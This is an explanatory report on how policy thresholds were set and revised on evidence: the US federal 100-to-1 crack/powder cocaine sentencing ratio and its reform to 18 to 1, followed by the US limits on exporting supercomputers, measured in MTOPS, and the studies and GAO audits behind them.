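The thresholds mostly caught people who did not hold the roles Congress had in mind. In the coded sample, 59.6% of crack defendants were street-level sellers and 5.5% were high-level dealers. By 2000, two-thirds were street-level. Only 5.9% had the managing roles for which Congress intended the five-year minimum, and 15.2% had the leading roles for which it intended the ten-year minimum. The U.S. Sentencing Commission consulted the four agencies and concluded in its *Special Report to the Congress* (1997) that 5 grams of crack indicated a street-level dealer. That weight makes 10 to 50 doses, worth a few hundred dollars, while 500 grams of powder makes at least 2,500 doses, worth $32,500 or more.

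The powder thresholds weren't much better at identifying high-ranking offenders. In 2000, 60% of powder offenders were street dealers or couriers, and about a quarter had managing or leading roles. This finding is evidence against using drug weight as a proxy for rank as much as against the crack-to-powder ratio.

Another assumption held up fairly well. In 1988 Congress had added a five-year minimum for possessing more than 5 grams of crack, on the theory that anyone with that much was a dealer. The commission checked the 32 defendants sentenced in 1993 for possessing more than the statutory amount and found that prosecutors had originally charged 24 of them with distribution.

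By 2007, wholesalers made up a larger share of cocaine offenders than in 2000, and a larger share of cases involved weapons, injuries or other aggravating conduct. The commission kept its conclusions because most offenders still had low-level roles and most cases still involved no aggravating conduct.

### Who received the longer sentences

The commission could measure the law's effects without medical research. In 1993, 88.3% of crack traffickers sentenced in federal court were black, compared with 27.4% of powder traffickers. In 2000 the shares were about 85% and 30.5%.

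Crack offenders got longer sentences than powder offenders on average, but the gap is much wider among people with similar drug weights, because powder dealers tend to handle far larger amounts. The last two rows use the Justice Department's own calculations, which the commission quoted in 2002.

| Traffickers compared | Crack | Powder |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sent to prison in 1993 (mean) | 126.6 months | 96.0 months |
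| Everyone sentenced in 2000 (mean) | 118 months | 74 months |
| Roughly 50 to 150 grams, 1993 (median) | 120 months | 18 months |
| Less than 25 grams (mean) | 64.8 months | 13.6 months |
| Smallest amounts, little or no criminal record (mean) | 33 months | 4 months |

One federal case described in the 1995 report shows how the ratio could affect people in a single chain of supply. Two people bought about 255 grams of powder and cooked it at home. It should have made around 200 grams of crack but made only 88. When they complained, the supplier agreed to replace the powder for free. They took the 88 grams back to him, and officers arrested them before the exchange.

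All three were first-time offenders. The supplier's guideline range was 33 to 41 months, with no mandatory minimum. Each buyer's range was 121 to 151 months, with a mandatory minimum of ten years. To face that minimum, the supplier would have had to sell 5,000 grams of powder, nearly twenty times as much as he did. The commission called the details extreme but the pattern typical. In its sample, street-level crack sellers served almost as long on average as the mid-level powder dealers who supplied them.

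The 1995 report also draws on a Bureau of Justice Statistics study in which Douglas McDonald and Kenneth Carlson asked why black defendants' federal sentences had become longer than white defendants'. Among crack traffickers, differences in drug weight, criminal record, weapons and pleas explained all the racial variation in prison terms. The gap had widened mainly because of the crack penalty. McDonald and Carlson estimated that if courts had sentenced crack and powder traffickers identically for the same weight, the sentencing gap between black and white cocaine traffickers would have slightly reversed.

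### Joining the premises to the effects

A racial gap of this size doesn't by itself prove a disparate effect. In the example of the city of pizzerias, the oven rule was open to objection because grill owners were just as likely to have fires. The equivalent comparison here is between crack dealers and powder dealers, and Congress assumed the two were not alike. If a gram of crack really did a hundred times as much harm as a gram of powder, the longer sentences would be deserved, regardless of the race of the people serving them.

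The U.S. Sentencing Commission's case on race therefore depended on its findings about the premises. Once it had found crack only somewhat more harmful than powder, crack and powder dealers were roughly comparable, and most of the extra prison time for crack had no justification. The commission argued in 1995 that, to the extent that the ratio was too high, the excess punishment fell mostly on racial minorities. It made the same argument in 2002. The argument didn't require showing that Congress meant to harm anyone, and the commission found no evidence of racial bias behind the law.

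Some critics also claimed that federal authorities were catching black crack dealers and missing white ones. The commission could not test this, because nobody knows the racial makeup of all crack traffickers, including those never caught. In 1997 it noted that most crack users were white, but users aren't necessarily dealers. The argument from the failed premises doesn't depend on this information, because it compares convicted offenders.

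Michael Gelacak, the commission's vice chairman, wanted crack and powder treated the same and thought his colleagues were too cautious. In a separate opinion attached to the 1997 report, he compared the ratio to giving a drunk driver who kills someone a harsher sentence for getting drunk on cheap wine than on Scotch. The analogy works only if the two drinks are equally dangerous, and the commission didn't accept that crack and powder were.

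### The case for punishing crack more

In 2002, the Justice Department argued for keeping the 100-to-1 ratio. It cited research estimating that urban crime in 1991 would have been 10% lower without crack, and it linked homicide trends more closely to crack than to any other major drug. It believed violence was more likely because crack sellers made many small sales and competed in small groups for territory. The department argued that raising sentences only for defendants who carried guns or hurt people would miss much of this harm.

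The commission conceded that its weapon and injury figures could not capture crimes such as prostitution to pay for the drug. It also agreed that crack's greater addictiveness and its link to crime justified some difference in the thresholds, but it rejected the 100-to-1 ratio. It wanted longer sentences for defendants to whom a particular harm could be traced, and a lower starting point for everyone else. When the Justice Department suggested narrowing the gap by raising powder penalties instead, its own witness, Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson, said he knew of no specific information that those penalties were too low.

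Supporters of the ratio also argued that minority neighbourhoods stood to gain most from strict enforcement because crack had damaged them most, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Report on Cocaine and Federal Sentencing Policy*. The commission agreed that Congress had wanted to protect these neighbourhoods, but replied in 2002 that the same communities, and many of their representatives, were now asking for the law to change. Those requests are evidence of what people wanted, but they don't settle whether long sentences had made the neighbourhoods safer, and the commission's sentencing records could not show that either.

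In 1995 the commission acknowledged that Congress's unconfirmed beliefs might still be right, but it found the lack of evidence "troublesome" when the law punished one form of a drug so much more heavily than another. In effect it put the burden of proof on the ratio's defenders. Someone who thought Congress deserved the benefit of the doubt could read the same research and favor keeping the ratio, at least until better studies appeared.

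The evidence against the 100-to-1 ratio didn't show what the ratio should be. The commission's 1995 report said that no test can determine the proper punishment for selling a drug, and it declined to name a ratio. In 2002, with the 1986 ratio still in force, the commission considered giving crack the same threshold for a five-year minimum as another drug. Matching methamphetamine mixtures would have set it at 50 grams, and matching heroin at 100 grams. The commission settled on at least 25 grams, or a ratio of no more than 20 to 1, partly because drug agents reported that mid-level crack dealers sold by the ounce, which is about 28 grams.

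## How the cocaine ratio was changed, and why it took fifteen years

In February 1995 the U.S. Sentencing Commission unanimously advised Congress to reduce the 100-to-1 ratio, but Congress didn't do so until August 2010. The commission's first report already contained most of the case against the ratio, so a lack of evidence can't explain the delay. The commission tried four times, and its attempts differed in how large a change it sought and in what would happen if Congress did nothing.

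| Year | What the commission did | Crack needed for the five-year penalty | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Amended the guidelines and sent Congress a bill to change the statute | 500 grams, as for powder | 4–3 | Congress passed a law blocking the amendment |
| 1997 | Gave advice | 25 to 75 grams | Unanimous | Congress did nothing |
| 2002 | Gave advice | At least 25 grams | Unanimous | Congress did nothing |
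| 2007 | Shortened the guideline ranges for crack and repeated its 2002 advice | Still 5 grams by statute; at least 25 advised | Unanimous | The amendment took effect, and Congress changed the statute in 2010 |

### The amendment Congress blocked

Ghosh's *Congressional Administration During the Crack Wars* reconstructs the first attempt to change the ratio from the commission's archives and interviews with former members and staff. In May 1994 William Hughes, whose House subcommittee had worked on the 1986 thresholds, told the commission's chairman that members of Congress might be willing to change them, and asked what the new penalties should be. The chairman replied that the commission wasn't ready to recommend any. Congress ordered a report instead, but before the commission finished it, Republicans won both houses in November 1994 after promising new mandatory minimums. Four of the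 seven commissioners, including the new chairman, Judge Richard Conaboy, had only just arrived.

Conaboy was wary of naming a ratio and warned his colleagues that any number they picked might be open to the same objections as 100 to 1. At the April 1995 meeting he still proposed 1 to 1, along with longer sentences for drug traffickers who had weapons. Some members hadn't expected to vote on it that day. One of them, Commissioner Goldsmith, suggested equal treatment for small amounts and a ratio of 4 or 5 to 1 for larger ones, then withdrew the idea. Conaboy's proposal passed by one vote.

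The dissenters also wanted to revise the 100-to-1 ratio, but they thought equal treatment would ignore how addictive crack was and how easily dealers could market it. Goldsmith favoured a ratio between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 in dissent. Conaboy stressed this common ground at congressional hearings and told the Senate that the commission would "try anything" to reach a compromise. By then the Justice Department had circulated a draft law rejecting the amendment. The department objected that some offences with a five- or ten-year minimum might end up with no required prison term.

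On 30 October 1995, two days before the amendment was due to take effect, President Clinton signed Public Law 104-38, which disapproved it. Amendments take effect by default, but the Justice Department, both houses of Congress and the President all opposed this one. The law also ordered the commission to try again and, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission recounted in 2002, required that crack sentences generally exceed powder sentences for the same weight, which ruled out a 1-to-1 ratio.

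Ghosh doubts that a more modest proposal of 10 or 20 to 1, or even a unanimous vote for 1 to 1, would have survived that Congress. She quotes Christopher Edley, who had worked in Clinton's White House and suspected that nobody could have presented the change to the public as anything but a "soft-on-crime retreat".

### Advice that Congress ignored

The defeat made the commission cautious. According to Ghosh, members feared for its funding and even its existence, and they told their successors about the defeat as a warning to act unanimously and consult Congress first. By October 1998 every commissioner who had worked on the first two reports had left, and for a time all seven seats were empty. Ghosh describes the slow confirmation of replacements as one way Congress showed its displeasure.

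In 1997 the U.S. Sentencing Commission deliberately gave Congress ranges to choose from. It recommended that the five-year minimum start at between 25 and 75 grams of crack and between 125 and 375 grams of powder. These ranges allowed a powder-to-crack ratio anywhere from under 2 to 1 up to 15 to 1. This time the commission sent no guideline amendment, so nothing would change unless Congress passed a law.

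It also proposed to narrow the gap partly by punishing powder more heavily, because nearly all cocaine starts out as powder and is easy to convert to crack. Some members of Congress wanted to raise the powder penalties and leave the crack penalties alone. In 2000 the Senate voted, by a margin of one, to cut the five-year threshold for powder from 500 grams to 50. This would have produced a ratio of 10 to 1 without shortening any crack sentences. The measure never became law, but it showed the risk that a legislature will respond to criticism of a ratio by making the lighter penalty heavier.

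In 2002 the commission therefore advised Congress on both drugs, recommending that it raise the crack thresholds to at least 25 and 250 grams and leave the powder thresholds where they were. The commission's chair, Judge Diana Murphy, told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Diana E. Murphy* (2002) that the commission had considered amending the guidelines that spring. After consulting several members of the subcommittee, it had decided to send recommendations first and then work with Congress. Joe Biden, the subcommittee's chairman, had helped establish the 100-to-1 ratio and now conceded that Congress might have got it wrong. Two Republican senators, Jeff Sessions and Orrin Hatch, already had a bill to set the ratio at 20 to 1 by raising penalties for powder and lowering them for crack. Congress passed neither the commission's proposal nor the senators' bill.

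### A smaller amendment and a court ruling

In 2007 the commission again used its power to amend the guidelines. It lowered the guideline levels for crack by two as an interim measure, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Report to the Congress* (2015). For someone with little or no criminal record and 50 grams of crack, the range fell from 121–151 months to 97–121. The ten-year minimum still applied, but it was now inside the range instead of below it. Congress let the amendment take effect on 1 November, and from March 2008 courts could apply it to people already in prison.

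Some of the commission's allies wanted it to go further. In the ACLU's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Issues New Recommendations on Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, legislative director Caroline Fredrickson expressed disappointment that the commission had gathered so much evidence for treating crack and powder cocaine equally but had not recommended doing so.

Until then, the courts had offered defendants little help. In 1994 Clyde Cahill, a federal trial judge, wrote that the crack law was "directly responsible for incarcerating nearly an entire generation of young black American men". An appeals court reversed his decision the same year. *Crack Cocaine and Equal Protection* (Larkin, 2014) explains that the appeals courts found no racial bias behind the ratio and considered it rational, because Congress could reasonably have believed that crack was more addictive than powder and easier to hide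 and sell. Since a reasonable belief was enough to uphold the law, a commission report showing that the law exaggerated the difference was not enough to strike it down.

The guidelines had been advisory since *Booker*, and in December 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Kimbrough v. United States* that a judge could go below the range because he disagreed with the ratio itself. The Court noted that the commission had taken the ratio from the 1986 statute without basing it on sentencing data, and had since reported that the ratio led to disproportionate sentences. A judge who rejected the ratio was therefore disagreeing with a number that the commission itself did not defend. In *Spears v. United States* (2009), the Court added that judges could substitute a ratio of their own.

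Judges used this freedom. Between 2008 and 2010 the share of crack sentences within the guideline range fell, mainly because judges went below it without a request from prosecutors. The commission's reports had thus changed sentences before they changed the statute, though judges still couldn't go below a mandatory minimum on these grounds.

### Why the 2007 amendment survived

The most obvious difference between the 1995 and 2007 amendments is the size of the change. The 2007 amendment took about two years off the bottom of the sentencing range for 50 grams of crack. The 1995 amendment would have replaced that range with the far lower one for the same amount of powder. It would also have left the guidelines far out of line with the mandatory minimums unless Congress passed the accompanying bill, a conflict the 2007 amendment did not create.

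The commission was also united in 2007, whereas in 1995 three of its members had written to Congress to explain why they disagreed with the majority. But it had been united in 1997 and 2002 as well, and Congress ignored it both times.

Crime had fallen since 1995. Barkow (2012) notes in *Sentencing Guidelines at the Crossroads of Politics and Expertise* that homicide rates returned to 1960s levels between 1992 and 1999 and that the national crime rate reached a historic low in 2000. This probably made leniency less risky for politicians. It can't be the whole explanation, because the 2002 recommendations came after most of that decline and still failed. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress by 2007, which may have mattered more.

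Judges complained about the ratio to the commission's staff in the early 1990s. In 1997, 27 federal judges who had been chief federal prosecutors in their districts told Congress that the gap was unjustified, and in 2002, 28 such judges told the commission the same. Because judges had objected all along, their opposition can't explain why the outcome changed. The Justice Department was still defending the ratio in 2002 but publicly supported changing it in 2009, which helps explain the statute more than the amendment.

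Two amendments are too few to separate these causes, but the attempt between them, in 2002, narrows the list. By then the commission already had three reports, a unanimous vote, lower crime rates and support from judges. It lacked a friendlier Congress and a proposal that would take effect unless Congress blocked it. In 2007 it had both, and the change it proposed was small enough that nobody assembled a majority to stop it.

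However, the more cautious 2007 amendment left every crack range tied to thresholds that the commission had opposed for twelve years. Barkow argues that when a legislature sets mandatory minimums without careful research, a commission should apply them where the law requires and rely on its own expertise everywhere else. By that standard, the 1995 amendment was better.

### The Fair Sentencing Act

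In *The State of Federal Cocaine Sentencing Policy* (2008), John Steer and Mark Allenbaugh thought Congress was ready to change the ratio. Steer had been the commission's vice chair until the year before, so he was hardly a neutral observer, and the change took another two and a half years. In June 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder committed the Justice Department to ending the disparity and referred to the commission's report. The Senate passed the Fair Sentencing Act on 17 March 2010 by unanimous consent, which any single senator could have prevented by objecting, according to the Federalist Society's *Proposals to Eliminate Sentencing Disparities Between Crack and Powder Cocaine Offenses*. The act became law on 3 August.

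The act raised the crack threshold for the five-year minimum from 5 grams to 28, and for the ten-year minimum from 50 grams to 280. It left the powder thresholds alone, so the ratio fell to about 18 to 1. It also repealed the five-year minimum for possessing crack and required the commission to increase guideline ranges for traffickers who used violence, bribed officers or exploited vulnerable people. Murphy had asked for nearly all of this in 2002. Congress also ordered lower ranges for some people with minimal roles, such as those whose partners had pressured them into helping.

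The commission then rewrote its crack guidelines to match the new law. It began with a temporary emergency amendment, then made the change permanent in November 2011 and applied it to people already in prison.

### Where the number 18 came from

Critics of the new ratio complain that it was a political bargain and that Congress had no more evidence for 18 than for 100. In *United States v. Williams* (2011), a federal judge in Iowa took up this complaint. He had been treating crack and powder equally in his guideline calculations. When he heard about the act, he assumed Congress had persuasive evidence for 18 to 1 and expected to switch to it. He found no such evidence and stayed with 1 to 1.

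The critics are right about the ratio. It comes from dividing 500 grams of powder by 28 grams of crack, not from a measurement showing that crack does 18 times as much harm.

The 28-gram threshold has somewhat better support. It is about an ounce, the unit in which mid-level crack dealers reportedly sold, so it fits the purpose of the five-year minimum much better than 5 grams did. But the evidence is thin. Murphy cited a 2001 memorandum from the Drug Enforcement Administration's congressional affairs office, not a market survey. The 280-gram threshold has no such basis and just preserves the 1986 act's practice of setting the ten-year threshold at ten times the five-year one.

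The new ratio of 18 to 1 was just under the commission's limit of 20 to 1. Someone who thinks crack is two or three times as harmful as powder can still call the new ratio unjustified, based on much the same evidence that ended the 100 to 1 ratio.

### Whether the reports mattered

Politics might have changed the law without any reports. The findings were much the same in 1995 and 2007, while crime rates, the majority in Congress and the Justice Department's position all changed. The legal scholar Randall Kennedy doubted that any argument from the commission could have persuaded Congress or the President in 1995. Cost may also have mattered, since federal prisons were 36% over capacity in 2010 and Barkow finds that cost estimates influence legislators more than any other data from sentencing commissions.

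This argument explains the law's timing well, but its content less well. Politicians who only wanted a smaller gap could have raised the penalties for powder, as the Senate had voted to do in 2000. The commission had favoured that approach in 1997 but dropped it in 2002. Reason's *Another Crack at Crack Sentences* reported that by 2007 the commission saw no evidence for longer powder sentences. The 2010 act lowered penalties for crack and left powder's thresholds unchanged. This matches the 2002 advice closely enough that coincidence is unlikely, although senators could have reached the same compromise for their own reasons.

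Barkow believes that data a legislature once ignored can influence policy later, when political conditions are favorable. She writes that Congress referred to the commission's research when it passed the act, but her footnote cites Holder's speech, which is better evidence about the Justice Department than about Congress. The reports' role in *Kimbrough* is easier to establish because the Supreme Court gave its reasons in writing.

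Ghosh thinks the failed amendment did some good. It prompted the Clinton administration, which still opposed the change, to examine how its prosecutors charged crack defendants, and it led later commissioners to collect data on racial inequality in sentencing. She doesn't claim this made up for the defeat. A politically shrewder commission might have won a smaller change sooner, or won nothing and left later reformers a weaker record.

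### What happened after 2010

Congress ordered the U.S. Sentencing Commission to study the act's effects, and the commission reported on them in 2015. It used data only up to 2013 wherever its own across-the-board 2014 cut in drug sentences might have distorted the figures.

The number of crack traffickers sentenced in federal court fell by half, from 4,730 in 2010 to 2,366 in 2014. The act was probably one cause among several. The number had been falling since 2008, and in 2013 the Justice Department told prosecutors to seek mandatory minimums in fewer drug cases. State prosecutors may also have taken over some cases, but the commission lacked the data to check.

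The commission found that 5,984 people sentenced in the three years after the act received shorter sentences than they would have under the old law. Their sentences averaged 71 months instead of an estimated 106. By December 2014, courts had also shortened the sentences of 6,880 people who were in prison when the guidelines changed. The commission expected the two groups together to spend 29,653 fewer years in prison.

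The act reduced the number of black defendants in crack trafficking cases but not their share. The number fell from about 3,700 in 2010 to about 2,000 in 2014 because there were far fewer cases, while the share rose from 78.7% to 83.4%.

The higher thresholds didn't lead prosecutors to more important dealers. The commission compared samples of cases from 2009 and 2013 and found little change in what defendants had done, with street-level dealing still the most common role. It presented this as evidence that the remaining defendants were no more serious offenders than the earlier ones. The finding also suggests that a 28-gram threshold still exposes many people to a five-year minimum that Congress did not intend for them.

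Lower penalties didn't make defendants less willing to help prosecutors. The share of crack defendants who got a shorter sentence for cooperating stayed stable from 2005 to 2013, a period that covers both the 2007 amendment and the act. Crack use didn't rise either. In a national household survey, the share of 18- to 25-year-olds who had used crack in the past year fell from 1.0% in 2005 to 0.3% in 2013, and among older adults it fell from 0.5% to 0.3%. The survey misses people in prison or living on the street, and the decline began before the act, so we can't conclude that shorter sentences reduced drug use. But the survey is evidence against the fear that they would cause a surge in it.

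Between 2008 and the act, average crack sentences drifted further below the guideline minimum, as one would expect after *Kimbrough* let judges reject the ratio. After the act, the two moved together again. Judges seem to have followed the guidelines more closely once the thresholds were less extreme, although prosecutors were also agreeing to more sentences below the range.

In 2015, the best available evidence on reoffending was still Hunt and Peterson's finding that early release under the 2007 amendment had made no statistically significant difference. The commission planned a separate study of people released early because of the act.

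### The remaining gap

The act's new thresholds applied only to people sentenced on or after 3 August 2010. The commission could apply its own revised guidelines to people sentenced earlier, but it couldn't change their mandatory minimums. Someone sentenced in July 2010 for 10 grams of crack therefore still had a five-year minimum that no longer applied to someone sentenced in September for the same amount. Congress didn't address this until the First Step Act, which President Trump signed in December 2018. That law let people with the older sentences ask a court to resentence them as if the 2010 thresholds had been in force.

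Congress has come close to equal treatment without adopting it. Biden introduced a 1-to-1 bill in 2007, while running for president. In 2021 the House passed another, the EQUAL Act, but the Senate did not. A last effort in that Congress failed in December 2022 (Townhall, *Congress Misses Another Chance to Correct Blatantly Unjust Crack Penalties*, 2022), which left the ratio at 18 to 1.

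## Computer export limits: an earlier compute threshold revised on evidence

Congress took fifteen years to act on the evidence about crack, but the President could change the American limits on exporting fast computers without a new statute. Between 1991 and 2002, they rose from 195 MTOPS to 190,000. Unlike training compute, MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) measures speed.

The US government feared that hostile countries would use American computers to design nuclear weapons, break codes and hunt submarines. Officials couldn't know in advance what a buyer would calculate, so they used speed as a proxy. A machine's official rating, called its Composite Theoretical Performance, combined the speeds of its processors and adjusted for the length of the numbers they handled. Manufacturers could work out the rating from a machine's design, and it didn't depend on the software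 the buyer ran.

### Why the limits kept going out of date

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Computer performance grew faster than that in the 1990s because manufacturers also began putting many processors into one machine. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) found in *Building on the Basics* that the multiprocessor machines sold by workstation makers had become about a hundred times faster in three years.

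The United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to control supercomputer exports together, and for seven years they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a threshold of 160 million floating-point operations a second, the peak speed of the Cray-1, a supercomputer from the 1970s. The two governments settled on a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations a second (MTOPS) in 1991.

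By early 1993 some desktop workstations were over that limit. An employee of Silicon Graphics, which built them, challenged President Clinton about it when he visited the company. His administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS that September but agreed to 1,500 in talks with Japan, and the new limit took effect in February 1994. A year later the administration was reviewing the limit again. Goodman and colleagues complained that the government tended to put off reviews until industry pressure forced one.

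### A threshold between two bounds

For the 1995 review, the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned the study by Goodman and colleagues, who had about three months to do it. They began with three premises behind the controls:

- Some important military problems need very fast computers.
- Some countries of concern have the scientists and armed forces to make use of such computers.
- Governments and manufacturers can keep the machines away from those countries.

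Goodman and colleagues derived two bounds from their premises, and a threshold is defensible only between them. The lower bound, from the last premise, is the speed of the fastest machine that has become too widespread to control. A limit below it burdens exporters and does little to restrict access. The upper bound, from the premise about military problems, is the speed at which the next group of important military uses begins. A limit above it allows the export of machines capable of those uses.

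To find the lower bound, Goodman and colleagues looked at a machine's size and age, how many the maker had sold, whether it was sold through dealers, the price of the cheapest version, and how easily an owner could upgrade it. Upgrades were a particular problem because a buyer could legally get a small version for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, then add processor boards without the manufacturer knowing. They assumed that such machines became uncontrollable two years after they first shipped, when a second-hand market had formed.

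For the upper bound, they asked people who ran military programs for the smallest computer that would do the job, and looked up its rating. The answer often depended on a deadline. If an army needs to break a code within 24 hours, a computer that takes a week is of little use. They also drew on Defense Department data covering hundreds of research and testing programs.

The lower bound was roughly 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, with projections of 4,800 for 1996 and 7,600 for 1997. One group of military uses, including submarine-detection sensors and radar imaging, fell between 7,000 and 8,000 MTOPS. A second group, including military weather forecasting and simulations of nuclear blasts, fell between 10,000 and 15,000. The table applies these figures to four possible limits.

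| Limit (MTOPS) | In 1995, with a lower bound of 4,200 | In 1997, with a lower bound of 7,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500, the limit then in force | Too low to enforce | Too low to enforce |
| 6,000 | Defensible | Too low to enforce |
| 9,000 | Enforceable, but gives up the uses at 7,000 to 8,000 | Defensible, since most of those uses are already lost |
| 12,000 | Enforceable, but also gives up some uses above 10,000 | Enforceable, but gives up some uses above 10,000 |

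A limit of 6,000 would have become obsolete in two years even if it had been set correctly. Goodman and colleagues therefore recommended repeating the analysis at least once a year. They also allowed that the test might one day produce no number, because a limit would protect nothing if widely available computers became fast enough for every important military use.

### Which premises survived

In 1991 the White House justified the controls mainly by the danger of nuclear weapons and missiles. Goodman and colleagues found that a country could design a first nuclear weapon on computers anyone could buy, and that codebreakers could split their work among many ordinary machines. They concluded that neither use could justify the controls any longer.

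They found a better reason in computers that armed forces use in the field. Nearly all the examples they examined, such as defending ships against cruise missiles, needed at least 7,000 MTOPS. Many of these computers had to fit in an aircraft or a ship, so a room full of linked workstations could not replace them. The premise that some military problems need very fast machines therefore held, but not for the problems the government usually named.

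Both bounds were less certain than the figures suggest. Companies' estimates of how many machines they could sell before losing track of them ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Goodman and colleagues conceded that some models might become uncontrollable after one year instead of two, which would raise the lower bound. The estimates of military needs came from American users, but scientists with slower computers sometimes write more efficient programs, so other countries may have needed less speed than the study assumed.

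The study gave only a rough indication of what countries of concern could do with fast computers and left that question mainly to foreign-policy officials and the intelligence agencies.

Two of the three authors were university researchers and the third ran a consulting engineering firm. They stated that the opinions were their own, but the Commerce Department paid for the work under a contract, and it also had a policy of promoting exports. Computer companies, which wanted higher limits, supplied much of the data on how widely their machines had spread. The evidence for the lower bound therefore came largely from firms that stood to gain from a high bound, though this does not show that the figures were wrong.

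### The 1996 limits and the auditors' objections

In January 1996 the administration replaced the single limit with four tiers of countries. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence. Exports to a second tier, covering much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. In the third tier, which included Russia and China, sales to civilian buyers needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS and sales to military buyers needed one from 2,000. The administration essentially banned sales to the fourth tier, countries the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

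The limit of 7,000 for civilian buyers was consistent with the study. It was just below the first group of military uses, and Goodman and colleagues had expected a limit there to last through 1996. The limit of 2,000 for military buyers was too low to fit the study, at less than half its lower bound. Officials could not explain to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, how they had chosen it. One possible defence is that even a limit that can't be fully enforced gives officials a reason to look at a sale, which Goodman and colleagues had suggested as a use for a low threshold.

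GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that the government issued 395 licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997, though the new limits may not explain the whole drop. Between January 1996 and September 1997, companies exported 77 of the faster computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences. The government also left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military, which was hard in China without intelligence that only the government had. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

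One of GAO's two main objections to the evidence was that Goodman and colleagues had no empirical support for calling machines uncontrollable, because they had never calculated what better tracking would cost. The other was that the study discussed only American uses of fast computers, although the departments had asked for an assessment of how countries of concern could use them. Goodman told the auditors that the government didn't collect the necessary data. The Defense Department hadn't made a threat assessment either, because nobody had told it to.

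The objection about control depended partly on what "available" means. GAO looked for foreign suppliers and found few. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market, Japan and Germany had controls of their own, and machines built in Russia, China and India were well behind. GAO concluded that third-tier countries couldn't readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. The Commerce Department replied that this was a Cold War view of the problem, since American machines were spreading through a global market.

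Both claims could be true. A country with no foreign supplier might still get an American machine from a dealer or buy one second-hand. Goodman and colleagues reported no count of computers diverted this way. Government agencies told GAO they had no evidence that countries of concern had illegally upgraded American machines. This lack of evidence gives little support for calling a machine uncontrollable, but the agencies might not have noticed an upgrade. Their inspections could confirm where a computer was but not how it was being used, and China didn't allow them until 1998.

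The missing threat assessment is the more serious gap, because without one the upper bound reflects what the American armed forces need rather than what an adversary could do. The Energy Department finished a study of nuclear uses in June 1998, two and a half years after the limits changed. It found that fast computers would help China's weapons programme most, particularly if a treaty banned nuclear tests. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines rated between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS than before, because they had collected data from their own tests that May. The speed a country needs thus depends on what else it has, such as test data, and a single upper bound for every country can't account for those differences.

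### Congress adds a notice period

Congress responded in its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. The act required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and gave the government ten days to object. The department also had to inspect every such machine after delivery. This gave the government back part of the decision about who counted as a military buyer.

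The act also slowed changes to the notice threshold. To raise it, the President had to send Congress a report justifying the increase, then wait 180 days (later 60) before it took effect. The report had to cover the military uses of computers at the new level and what those uses meant for national security, both of which the 1996 decision had left open.

The arrangement resembles the waiting period for federal sentencing guidelines, except that the President made the change without needing an independent commission to agree. He could raise the licence threshold for third-tier countries without a waiting period, as he did in August 2000. Until the notice threshold rose to match, exporters still had to report sales of computers with performance between the two thresholds.

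### Higher limits and thinner justifications

The Commerce and Defense departments released a second study in May 1998, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Advances in Computer Technology Make Export Controls More Difficult* (1998). In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer applied the two-bound test again and found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They had trouble finding extremely important military uses that a country of concern was likely to pursue and that a controllable computer would seriously affect. They also suggested rating each machine at the highest speed to which its owner could upgrade it, so that buyers could not avoid the controls by buying a small machine and adding processors.

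In the release announcing the study, the departments said the 1995 study had correctly predicted that machines above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. This was a generous test, because the 1995 study had put the lower bound for that year above 4,000 MTOPS and predicted about 7,500 for late 1996 or 1997. The availability of machines above 2,000 MTOPS is weak evidence that those higher figures were right.

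The limits then rose several times in quick succession. The table leaves out an increase in July 1999, which followed the second study.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Main evidence and who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Negotiations between the American and Japanese governments |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | A trade-promotion report by the administration, then talks with Japan |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian and 2,000 for military buyers in tier 3 | The first Goodman study, which the government commissioned, with data from industry and the armed forces |
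| August 2000 | 28,000 for tier 3 | The administration's own review |
| January 2001 | 85,000 for tier 3 | The President's report to Congress |
| January 2002 | 190,000 for tier 3 | The President's report, based on computers about to reach the market |

Clinton sent Congress the report for the 2001 increase on 19 January, the day before he left office, and the new notice threshold took effect 60 days later, according to *High Performance Computer Export*. The Bush administration more than doubled the limit a year later. IT World Canada reported that the administration expected large numbers of fast computers to reach the market in early 2002, mainly machines with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, and argued that other countries would sell them if the United States didn't.

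GAO continued to object, writing that it could not assess the July 1999 limits because the government had never clearly defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), which reviewed the 2002 increase, called for "More Thorough Analysis" in its subtitle. The administration's justification for that increase focused on availability, although the 1998 act also required it to address military uses.

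By then the government was applying mainly the lower bound of the two-bound test. Goodman and colleagues had explained in 1995 why this bound was easier to update. Anyone could do it quickly and cheaply from sales brochures, trade magazines and estimates of how many machines companies had sold, whereas the upper bound required interviews with weapons designers and intelligence about other countries' programmes. Computer companies had a reason to supply evidence for the lower bound but not for the upper. GAO was the most independent participant, since it answered to Congress and had no exports to promote, but it could only recommend that someone else do the work on the upper bound.

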